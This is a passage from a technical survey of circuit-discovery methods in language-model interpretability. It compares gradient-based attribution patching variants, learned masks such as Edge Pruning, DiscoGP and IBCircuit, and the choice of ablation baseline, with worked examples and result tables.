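This guarantees that every node has a path to the output, but not that it has a path from the input. Using absolute scores keeps components that make the correct answer less likely.

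### Saturation and integrated gradients

A more basic problem is that a gradient describes the metric only at the point where it is computed. Suppose the metric is $Y(a)=\min(a,1)$, with $a=3$ on the clean prompt and $a=0$ on the corrupted one. The true effect is $1-0=1$. At the clean point the metric is saturated, so small changes in $a$ have no effect and the estimate is 0. At the corrupted point the slope is 1, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives an estimate of 3.

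| Where the gradient comes from | Average gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean point, $a=3$ | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted point, $a=0$ | 1 | 3 |
| Mean of the two endpoints | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Five points: 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3 | 1/5 | 0.6 |
| The whole path from 0 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Averaging over the whole path gives the right answer because the integral of a slope is the total change. This is the idea behind integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring the importance of input tokens. Hanna and colleagues combined it with EAP to form EAP-IG. Let $e$ and $e'$ be the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The score is

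$$s(u,v)=(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v Y\!\left(e'+\tfrac{k}{m}(e-e')\right).$$

With $m=1$ this is plain EAP. Because the method blends the embeddings, the same $m$ runs can be used for every edge. But an activation deep in the network may not move in a straight line as the embeddings do, so the estimate, which was exact in the example, may not be exact in general. EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence as a metric. Plain EAP cannot, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the unmodified clean run, so its gradient there is zero for every edge.

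Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG with $m=5$ and exact patching of single edges on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They scaled faithfulness so that 0 is the model's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 is its performance on clean ones.

| Task | EAP and EAP-IG | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Both level off near 0.6 with logit difference | Quickly passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias in pronouns | Both pass 0.8 | Better up to 500 edges |
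| Greater-Than | EAP-IG ahead by about 0.1 in small circuits | No clear lead |
| Country of a capital city | EAP-IG ahead by at least 0.2 at every size | No clear lead |
| Subject–verb agreement | EAP fails below 1,000 edges, EAP-IG doesn't | Doesn't fail |
| Category of a word ("diamonds" are "gems") | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL reaches 1, EAP about half | Below EAP-IG with KL |

In the agreement task, EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which a faithful circuit must include. Pruning removed every edge from its circuits of 100 and 200 edges. On GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG again did better than EAP wherever the two differed noticeably.

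It is less clear why EAP-IG works. Its scores correlated with exact patching above 0.8 on every task, more strongly than EAP's. But its average error was hardly smaller than EAP's, and it ranked the full set of edges less accurately. Its advantage was confined to roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts did as well as EAP-IG on every task except agreement, so most of the benefit may come from using gradients from more than one point.

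Too much of a straight path can also lie in a flat region. If the clean value in the example were 30 instead of 3, all five evenly spaced points would have a gradient of zero. To avoid such regions, *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the model.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference $z'-z$ but replaces the gradient with multipliers from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers by fixed rules. The backward pass runs as usual but treats certain factors as constants. For example, a normalisation layer divides by a measure of the stream's size, and RelP holds that divisor fixed. The GELU function in many MLP blocks multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP holds that factor fixed too.

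The same trick gives the correct effect in the saturation example, but only because the corrupted value is 0. At the clean point, the output is $3\times\tfrac13=1$. Holding the factor of $\tfrac13$ fixed while $a$ drops by 3 gives an effect of 1, using only one point. With a corrupted value of 0.5, the true effect is 0.5, but the estimate is about 0.83.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP in eight models on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. They made the corrupted prompts by swapping the two names' roles. The table gives the correlation with exact patching for four of the models, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

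| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching, so its gains for MLP outputs require almost no extra computation. The gains are much less convincing for Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. Correlation also doesn't measure errors in scale, so a method that doubled every effect would still score 1.

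In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for subject–verb agreement circuits in Pythia-70M. The nodes were features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent activations with a few active units that are easier to interpret. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. However, RelP needs its own choice of rules for each architecture.

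### Keeping token positions apart

EAP normally sums an edge's scores over all token positions, which can distort the ranking in two ways. An edge that scores +5 at one position and −5 at another sums to zero and drops out. An edge that scores 0.5 at each of 15 positions outranks one that scores 6 at a single position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both distortions on IOI in GPT-2 small. Preventing cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, whereas using a different subset of the data changed only 3.9%. The figures for the second distortion were similar.

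Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position. For edges within a position, it uses the EAP formula. Information moves between positions only through attention heads, so to score edges between positions, PEAP takes a head at one position and corrupts either its query or the key or value from one position it can attend to. It then recomputes the head's output exactly and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. The linear approximation therefore covers only the computation after the head.

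When prompts vary in length, the same position can hold different parts of the sentence, so Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans. For example, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can write and apply the labels. For the Greater-Than task, it initially put all four digits of the start year in one span. When also given the tokens that most influenced GPT-2's answer, it separated the last two digits, as the researchers had done by hand.

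PEAP was tested on Greater-Than and IOI in GPT-2 small, and on IOI and a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and 500 to evaluate it. In all four cases, position-aware circuits matched the model's top answer with far fewer edges than position-blind circuits, and on Greater-Than the difference was orders of magnitude. Part of this reduction is built into the comparison, because a position-blind circuit must include an edge at every position or at none. PEAP requires the same spans to appear in the same order in every prompt.

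### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, extended the Taylor expansion by one term to find out when the linear estimate misleads. With $\delta=z'-z$,

$$Y(x;z')-Y(x)=\delta^\top\nabla_z Y(x)+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\Phi(\delta).$$

The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with $z$. The remainder $\Phi$ shrinks with the cube of the patch size if the metric is smooth enough.

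When gradients are used to estimate the effect of patching a single neuron, most of the error arises in the layers after it rather than from the curvature of its own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that, across three models, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times larger than the neuron's own and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting for the neuron's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

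Their correction adds the second-order term, using a Hessian-vector product to avoid computing the full Hessian. A multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and computes a new gradient and curvature at each, so the bound on the remainder falls as $1/K^2$. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

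| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
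| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too costly |

On IOI, the five-step correction removes most of the error except in Pythia-410M. On factual recall, it removes little of the error. In Pythia-410M, the patches were too large for a quadratic approximation, and a single step doubled the error. A single step also fails on the saturation example, because both the slope and the curvature are zero at the clean point.

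Better estimates can change which heads a circuit includes. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranks seventh on IOI by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moves it up to 12th. On Greater-Than, the five-step version raises the overlap with the true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It also flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of these had estimates that far off.

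The main objection to this approach is that it takes more compute than measuring the effect directly. In these experiments, correcting the estimate for one head on one prompt takes two backward passes, or ten with five steps, while measuring the head's effect exactly takes one forward pass. The reliability score doesn't avoid this computation, since it also requires the second-order term. The diagnosis is therefore more useful than the correction, at least for single heads.

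### Correcting estimates with exact measurements

In a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use exact patching to correct the estimates. They observed that on a given prompt, the errors for many neurons have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of neurons exactly, takes the median error and adds it to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the neurons with the largest estimated effects.

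With 256 exact measurements per layer, the correction reduced the average error across three tasks by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same computing time only to measure the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma-2-9B, so the gain there may matter little for a small circuit.

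The method can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%. But on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%.

### What better estimates cannot change

A perfect estimate of a patching effect would still have the limitations of exact patching. In the earlier example of $y=\max(a,b)$, if either unit were noised alone, an accurate estimate of the effect would still be zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit. In the word-category task, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a more faithful circuit than exact patching did.

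The choice of corrupted prompt matters most because all the gradient scores above depend on the difference between a component's activations on the two prompts. Like exact patching, these scores miss any component whose activation is the same on both. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that different corrupted prompts for the same task can produce systematically different circuits. Haklay and colleagues tried to avoid this in their gender-bias test by averaging activations over four types of prompt, but those averages are also a choice of reference. In the saturation example, moving the corrupted value from 0 to 2 changes the true effect from 1 to 0, although the network and the clean prompt stay the same.

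## Learning a mask over the network

Mask learning evaluates a network's components together. It gives every node, edge or weight a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps that part and 0 switches it off. Gradient descent trains all of these numbers at once while the network's own weights stay frozen. Patching one component at a time, or estimating the result with gradients, instead scores each component with the rest of the network intact.

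Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the goal as a constrained optimisation problem:

$$\min_{C}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Big[D\big(p_G(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y\mid x,x')\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\frac{|C|}{|G|}\ge c.$$

Here $p_G$ is the full model's output distribution on the clean prompt $x$, and $p_C$ is the circuit's, with the corrupted prompt $x'$ supplying the values outside the circuit. $D$ is usually the KL divergence, and $c$ is the share of edges that the circuit must leave out. In practice, most methods replace the constraint with a penalty and minimise

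$$L(z)+\lambda R(z),$$

where $z$ is the mask, $L$ measures the departure from the full model, $R$ measures the circuit's size, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit. Other losses are possible. Circuit Probing, for example, trains a mask to make activations similar for inputs of the same class.

In the two-unit example, each unit is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, so its masked value equals its gate value. If the output is $\min(z_a,z_b)$, reducing the loss raises whichever gate is lower. With a small penalty, joint training brings both gates near 1 and the mask keeps both units, which denoising one unit at a time would miss. If the output is $\max(z_a,z_b)$, reducing the loss raises only the higher gate, while the penalty lowers the other towards 0. The mask then keeps one unit, as ACDC does, and the random starting values determine which one.

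### Gates that gradient descent can train

The natural size penalty is the number of parts kept. This number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and $n$ parts allow $2^n$ masks, too many to try. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this problem for a different purpose, compressing networks during training. They made each gate random and trained the parameters of its distribution. Their "hard concrete" gate, with the usual constants, is

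$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha}{\beta}\right),\qquad z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,1.2\,s-0.1)\big),$$

where $u$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\log\alpha$ is the trainable parameter and $\beta$ is a fixed temperature. The value $s$ always lies strictly between 0 and 1. Stretching it to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then cutting off the ends lets the gate take the values 0 and 1 exactly.

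With $\beta=0.5$ and $\log\alpha=0$, the gate is exactly 0 in 23% of draws and exactly 1 in another 23%. Raising $\log\alpha$ to 3 makes it exactly 1 in 86% of draws and exactly 0 in only 1.5%. The draws in between carry the gradient of the loss. The expected number of open gates is smooth and has a simple formula, which serves as the penalty:

$$R=\sum_i \sigma(\log\alpha_i+\beta\log 11).$$

Louizos and colleagues removed the noise after training and could leave some gates at fractional values. Circuit methods round these values because each part must be either in the circuit or out of it. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which masks weights this way, rounds by applying a threshold. Rounding can hurt performance if many gates are still fractional.

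An alternative is to round during training. A "straight-through" gate uses 0 or 1 when the network runs, but computes gradients as if it had used the unrounded $s$. Training therefore always uses an on-off mask, although Louizos and colleagues pointed out that the gradient is biased.

### Subnetwork probing

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) brought these gates to interpretability in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. They wanted to know whether BERT, a language model that encodes text, had learned grammatical properties such as parts of speech. The usual test is to train a small classifier on the model's activations, but a powerful enough classifier can learn the task even if the model has not. Cao and colleagues instead searched for a subset of BERT's weights that performs the task when all the others are set to zero. They still had to train an output layer to turn activations into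 labels. They kept the penalty at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half and then held it constant.

To find out how much this procedure could learn by itself, they repeated it on a BERT with randomized encoder weights. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Task | Trained BERT | Random encoder, trained word embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
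| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

Training the network made a clear difference, especially for the two harder tasks. But selecting weights and training an output layer also gave fairly good results in an untrained network. Part of the high score for parts of speech comes from the word embeddings, since many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

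### Edge Pruning

When Conmy and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing to the nodes of a circuit, it did worse than ACDC. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, masks edges instead. It fills a missing edge with its corrupted value, as ACDC does, but allows every mixture in between. Node $i$ receives

$$\sum_{j<i}\big(z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,y'_j\big),$$

where the sum runs over all earlier nodes, $y_j$ is node $j$'s output in the masked run and $y'_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. Every node now reads its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program must store these outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream. This takes considerably more memory.

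Edge Pruning uses hard concrete gates but no fixed penalty weight. If $s$ is now the current share of edges removed and $t$ the target, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2.$$

Gradient descent adjusts the mask to lower the total loss, while gradient ascent adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to raise it, so the penalty's weight grows as long as the mask falls short of the target. The target rises gradually from zero. Very small circuits were hard to obtain with edge gates alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a gate for each node that can close all its outgoing edges together. After training, they choose the rounding threshold so that the share of gates kept equals the average gate value.

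Edge Pruning was tested on prompts not used for training, because a mask with tens of thousands of trainable numbers could overfit to a training set that often had only 200 prompts. On a version of IOI with 30 templates, it found a circuit as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 2.65 times as many edges. With about 96.6% of the edges removed and 200 training prompts, its circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25 after 46 minutes, compared with 0.92 for ACDC after more than five hours. Training on 100,000 prompts lowered the divergence to 0.20 and took only five minutes longer, because the number of training steps stayed the same. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two tiny transformers compiled from known programs.

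CodeLlama-13B, with 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges, is the largest model to which any of the mask methods described here has been applied. Bhaskar and colleagues gave it logical expressions such as "(True and False) or (False and True)" to evaluate, either with an instruction or with three worked examples, and trained a mask for each format. The table gives the accuracy of each circuit in both formats.

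| Circuit | Edges | With an instruction | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Trained on instructions | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Trained on worked examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

The shared edges suggest that the model uses many of the same components for both formats. In its own format, each circuit's accuracy was within three percentage points of the full model's, but it gave a different answer from the full model on 9% to 10% of the prompts. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs. A circuit of a thousand edges is also still hard to interpret, and Bhaskar and colleagues managed to explain only a small region involving two heads.

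### DiscoGP and the case for zeros

An edge mask keeps or drops a connection but leaves the components at either end whole. DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, masks the weights inside the components as well. It uses straight-through gates for both kinds of mask and adds up three losses:

- The fidelity loss is low when the masked network gives a high probability to the full model's own answer.
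- The completeness loss is low when the rest of the network, run without the selected parts, spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers.
- The sparsity loss is the average probability-like score $\sigma(l_i)$ over the weights plus the same average over the edges, where $l_i$ is the trainable number behind each gate.

The completeness loss penalizes a mask that leaves a working duplicate outside the circuit. If $y=\max(a,b)$, a mask that keeps only $a$ satisfies the fidelity loss but not the completeness loss, because $b$ can still produce the answer.

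DiscoGP also replaces everything it removes with zeros. Yu and colleagues argue that using corrupted values instead is too lenient a test because they still carry much of the original information. On IOI, they measured an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the clean and corrupted activations that edges carry, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. For an unrelated sentence, the similarity was 0.597.

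These figures show that patching preserves most of the activation, but it may still change the answer, since a small difference between two activations can contain the whole difference between two names. Patching deliberately leaves out what the prompts share. When everything outside the circuit is set to zero, however, the circuit must also contain whatever the model needs to process an English sentence. This may be why DiscoGP's edge circuit for IOI includes every MLP block and more heads in the early layers than the manual circuit.

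In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) call the result a "sheaf", a set of weights and edges that can perform the task on its own. They compared joint masks, which cover both weights and edges, with masks over weights or edges alone. The table gives the accuracy when everything outside the mask is set to zero, and the share of weights and edges that the joint mask keeps.

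| Task | Edges only | Weights only | Both | Weights kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 1.79% | 2.03% |
| Gender of a pronoun | 88.4% | 97.1% | 98.5% | 1.58% | 3.88% |
| Determiner and noun, with an adjective between | 50.3% | 94.7% | 95.5% | 0.52% | 5.71% |
| Factual recall | 90.4% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 2.77% | 2.91% |

Most of the improvement over masking edges alone comes from masking weights. Adding edge masks to weight masks raises accuracy only slightly but removes most of the connections, which a weight mask leaves in place. In the same tests, ACDC's IOI circuit scored 51.6%, about the same as guessing between the two names. That comparison favours DiscoGP because ACDC selected its edges to work alongside corrupted activations, not zeros.

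### IBCircuit: noise in place of corrupted prompts

Writing a good corrupted prompt for every clean one is laborious, and for some tasks there is no obvious way to do it. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, avoid the need for them by using noise. For a mask over attention heads, each head's activation $h_i$ becomes

$$\hat h_i=\lambda_i h_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the trainable gate and $\epsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of that head's activations over a batch of prompts. The edge version mixes noise into each connection in the same way.

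The objective comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for finding a compressed representation that still predicts a target. One term is the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the noisy one. The other limits how much information passes through the gates. For a single activation, it is the divergence between the noisy activation and pure noise:

$$\tfrac12\lambda_i^2\,(1+d_i^2)-\lambda_i-\log(1-\lambda_i),$$

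where $d_i$ is the activation's distance from its mean, counted in standard deviations. This cost is zero for a closed gate and grows without limit as the gate approaches 1. An activation far from its average costs more to transmit because it carries more information. The combined loss that Bian and colleagues print is not the average of these terms, however. It merges the gates into a total before taking the logarithm, and defines that total as a negative number, so the formula can't be used exactly as written.

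After training, the components with the largest gates form the circuit. In GPT-2 small, IBCircuit's edge circuits were more faithful than ACDC's on IOI and Greater-Than. Its circuits of attention heads did better than ACDC's on IOI when they were small, but worse on Greater-Than. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, the circuits kept 30,000 to 70,000 of 2.2 million edges.

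Bian and colleagues also tried hard concrete gates in place of noise. On the Greater-Than task, the gates gave a better probability difference in circuits of fewer than about 45 heads, while noise worked better in larger circuits.

Although training needs no corrupted prompts, Bian and colleagues still used them to test their circuits, replacing all activations outside the circuit with activations from corrupted prompts. The noise used in training also serves as a reference activation. If a head has the same activation on every prompt in the batch, its noise has that value too, so closing its gate changes nothing. Like patching, IBCircuit therefore misses components that do the same thing on every prompt.

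### S3martCirc: learning what each node does

*S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn a node's importance and its role together, whereas the masks described so far only select components. The nodes are attention heads and single MLP neurons. Each has three trainable coefficients that should add up to 1: one for being unimportant, one for being a "passthrough" node that mainly moves information, and one for being a "functional" node that transforms it. A node belongs to the circuit if the sum of its two role coefficients is greater than its coefficient for being unimportant.

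Training alternates between two stages, after a warm-up that uses only the discovery stage:

1. The discovery stage masks the unimportant nodes and lowers a weighted sum of two losses, the KL divergence from the full model and the error on the correct answer.
2. The classification stage measures how much each selected node changes the pattern of similarities between tokens. A large change raises the functional coefficient, and a small one raises the passthrough coefficient.

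A further penalty favours few nodes and coefficients close to 0 or 1.

The similarity measure is crude for neurons because it rescales every output to length 1. A neuron outputs a single number per token, so the rescaling keeps only the number's sign. The roles are also very broad. Zheng and colleagues count name movers as functional because they raise the score of particular names, although these heads work by copying. On a second task, completing a three-letter acronym, S3martCirc recovered four of the eight heads in a circuit other researchers had found by hand.

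Zheng and colleagues score a circuit by removing it from the model and measuring how much accuracy drops. The table gives the average number of nodes and the drop in accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Model and task | S3martCirc: nodes | Drop in accuracy (%) | Activation patching: nodes | Drop in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 76 | 96 ± 3 | 39 | 71 ± 26 |
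| GPT-2, acronyms | 60 | 98 ± 1 | 35 | 55 ± 38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IOI | 35 | 69 ± 42 | 13 | 59 ± 42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, acronyms | 47 | 57 ± 3 | No connected circuit | – |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, IOI | 16 | 100 ± 0 | 12 | 33 (one run) |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, acronyms | 12 | 100 ± 0 | 32 | 100 (one run) |

S3martCirc did at least as much damage as patching in every case, but it usually removed more nodes to do so. On IOI in Llama, the damage varied so much across the three runs that at least one must have done little.

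A large drop in accuracy shows that the model depends on the removed nodes, but not that those nodes can perform the task alone, which is what faithfulness measures. Removing a node that supports nearly everything the model does would also cause a large drop. Conversely, removing the nodes selected by Edge Pruning (adapted to nodes) or IBCircuit caused no drop wherever the method returned a connected circuit. Both methods train their masks to preserve the behaviour, which, as with Matryoshka Attribution, need not select the components whose removal disables it. Their scores of zero therefore don't establish that their circuits are unfaithful.

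Zheng and colleagues credit the role coefficients for their method's advantage over other masks. The training schedule did matter in their experiments. When they finished discovery before starting classification, the drop on acronyms in GPT-2 shrank from 97.5% to 4.3%. But the loss for correct answers also matters, because results on IOI worsened sharply without it, and the other masks lack such a loss. Zheng and colleagues tested no variant entirely without the role stage, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning roles.

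### Sensitivity and self-made solutions

The size of a learned circuit depends on the penalty. In IBCircuit, a heavier penalty gives a smaller circuit that diverges more from the full model, and no setting is inherently correct. A workable setting can also be hard to find. On one of the compiled transformers, Bhaskar and colleagues found that Edge Pruning easily removed too much or too little until they lengthened training to 6,000 steps.

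Changing the random seed affects which edges survive more than how well the circuit works. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks from 12 seeds on each of three tasks. The circuits for each task were nearly equal in size and faithfulness, but the Jaccard similarity between their edge sets was mostly 0.5 to 0.7. A training penalty can reduce the overlap much further. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) penalised a second mask for reusing edges from the first and obtained two IOI circuits with 100% accuracy that shared only 4.1% of their edges.

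A more serious risk is that training assembles a subnetwork that performs the task in a way the full model doesn't. Masks are powerful enough to do this. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a learned mask over an image classifier's weights let it perform new tasks, and their own masks extracted some grammar from an encoder with random weights. The risk should be greatest for weight masks, which have millions of adjustable parts. An edge mask has far fewer, and in Edge Pruning each can only switch an edge between values that come from the clean and corrupted prompts. Training the mask to match the model's full output distribution, not just its correct answers, restricts it further.

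Bhaskar and colleagues looked for signs of this problem by deleting each edge of a circuit twice, once from the circuit and once from the full model. The two effects were almost proportional, but some edges that made no difference to the full model had a small effect on the circuit. The model may have backups that the circuit lacks, or the circuit may depend on a route that the model doesn't need. Faithfulness scores can't distinguish these explanations, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend checking any conclusion drawn from a circuit on the full model.

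## How the choice of corrupted input changes the circuit

Patching, gradient estimates of patching, and learned masks all depend on the value that replaces a component's activation. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* compares the values that researchers use.

| Replacement | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The whole activation, including its usual level | Nothing |
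| Mean over the task's prompts | Whatever varies between prompts | The usual level |
| Value from a random other prompt | Information about the current prompt | A natural value with information about the wrong prompt |
| Original value plus Gaussian noise | Some of the information, depending on the amount of noise | A blurred copy of the original |
| Value from a matched corrupted prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Everything they share |
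| Optimal constant | Whatever varies between prompts | The fixed value that disturbs the output least |

Replacing an activation can worsen the model's output in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts a value that misleads later layers. These layers may process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

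To separate the two effects, suppose a head outputs 4 on half of the prompts and 6 on the rest, and later layers subtract 5, so the correct output is −1 or 1.

| Replacement for the head's output | Resulting output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5 | 26 |
| Mean (5) | 0 | 1 |
| Random other prompt | −1 or 1, right half the time | 2 |
| Added noise with standard deviation 3 | Correct output plus noise | 9 |
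| Matched prompt with the opposite answer | Always the wrong one of the two | 4 |

With no information about the prompt, the network can achieve an error of 1 at best, so deleting that information accounts for 1 of the 26 points of error under zero ablation. The other 25 points arise because zero ablation makes the network output −5, a value it never normally produces.

Replacing a head's output with its mean can also disrupt later computation. Suppose the head outputs 4 on half the prompts and 6 on the other half, and later layers compute $(z-5)^2$ from its output $z$. The result is 1 on every prompt. Replacing $z$ with its mean, 5, changes the result to 0, because the head never outputs 5. Replacing it with 4 or 6 would leave the result at 1.

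Combining natural activations from different prompts can still put the network in an unnatural state. For example, one head might signal that a name has occurred twice while the rest of the network is processing three different names. Makou and colleagues note that taking the replacement value from another prompt of the same task avoids unnatural values but requires paired examples. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural range.

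Such a state can mislead researchers even if the output looks right. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a demonstration that patching part of an activation can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, although other researchers dispute how common this is. The paper tests ways of detecting the problem on a pretrained model with added pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. Because the experimenters added these pathways themselves, they know which interventions are misleading.

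### The optimal constant

Li and Janson propose choosing the replacement by optimisation. For a component $A$, the optimal constant is

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_A(x,a),M(x))\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the full model's output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with $A$ fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far the two differ. Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds an approximate solution.

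Among replacements that don't depend on the current prompt, the fixed value with the lowest expected loss does the least damage on average. A random replacement can't do better, because its expected loss is an average of the expected losses of fixed values. Any extra damage from zeros, means or random prompts must therefore be spoofing, in which the replacement passes false information about the prompt to later components.

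Li and Janson measured the damage from replacing each attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For the median component, the table shows the damage from the optimal constant as a share of the damage from each alternative. It also shows the rank correlation between each method's results and those from matched prompts with three unrelated names.

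| Replacement | Optimal constant's damage as a share | Correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Random other prompt | 18% | 0.83 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 32% | 0.83 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 33% | 0.83 |
| Matched corrupted prompt | 89% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.91 |

For a typical component, spoofing causes nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Matched prompts cause much less spoofing because they share most of their tokens with the clean prompt.

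The best constants depend on which other components are missing, so they are impractical for ACDC or EAP. Li and Janson instead train one constant for each node, together with a mask over the edges. Circuits can also look more faithful when these constants compensate for the missing components.

Replacing a head's activation with an optimal constant misses heads that have the same activation on every prompt, because the optimal constant equals that activation and the replacement changes nothing. IBCircuit's noise also misses these heads, since both methods define importance as information about the individual prompt.

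### Noise and token replacement

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its key tokens, as earlier studies of factual recall had done. The other replaces those tokens with similar ones. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name. Replacing it with the other name gives a valid IOI prompt with the opposite answer. They then restored the clean activation of one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect.

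The two corruptions detected different heads. With probability as the metric, token replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Noise detected two of those four heads and both negative name movers, but none of the three name movers.

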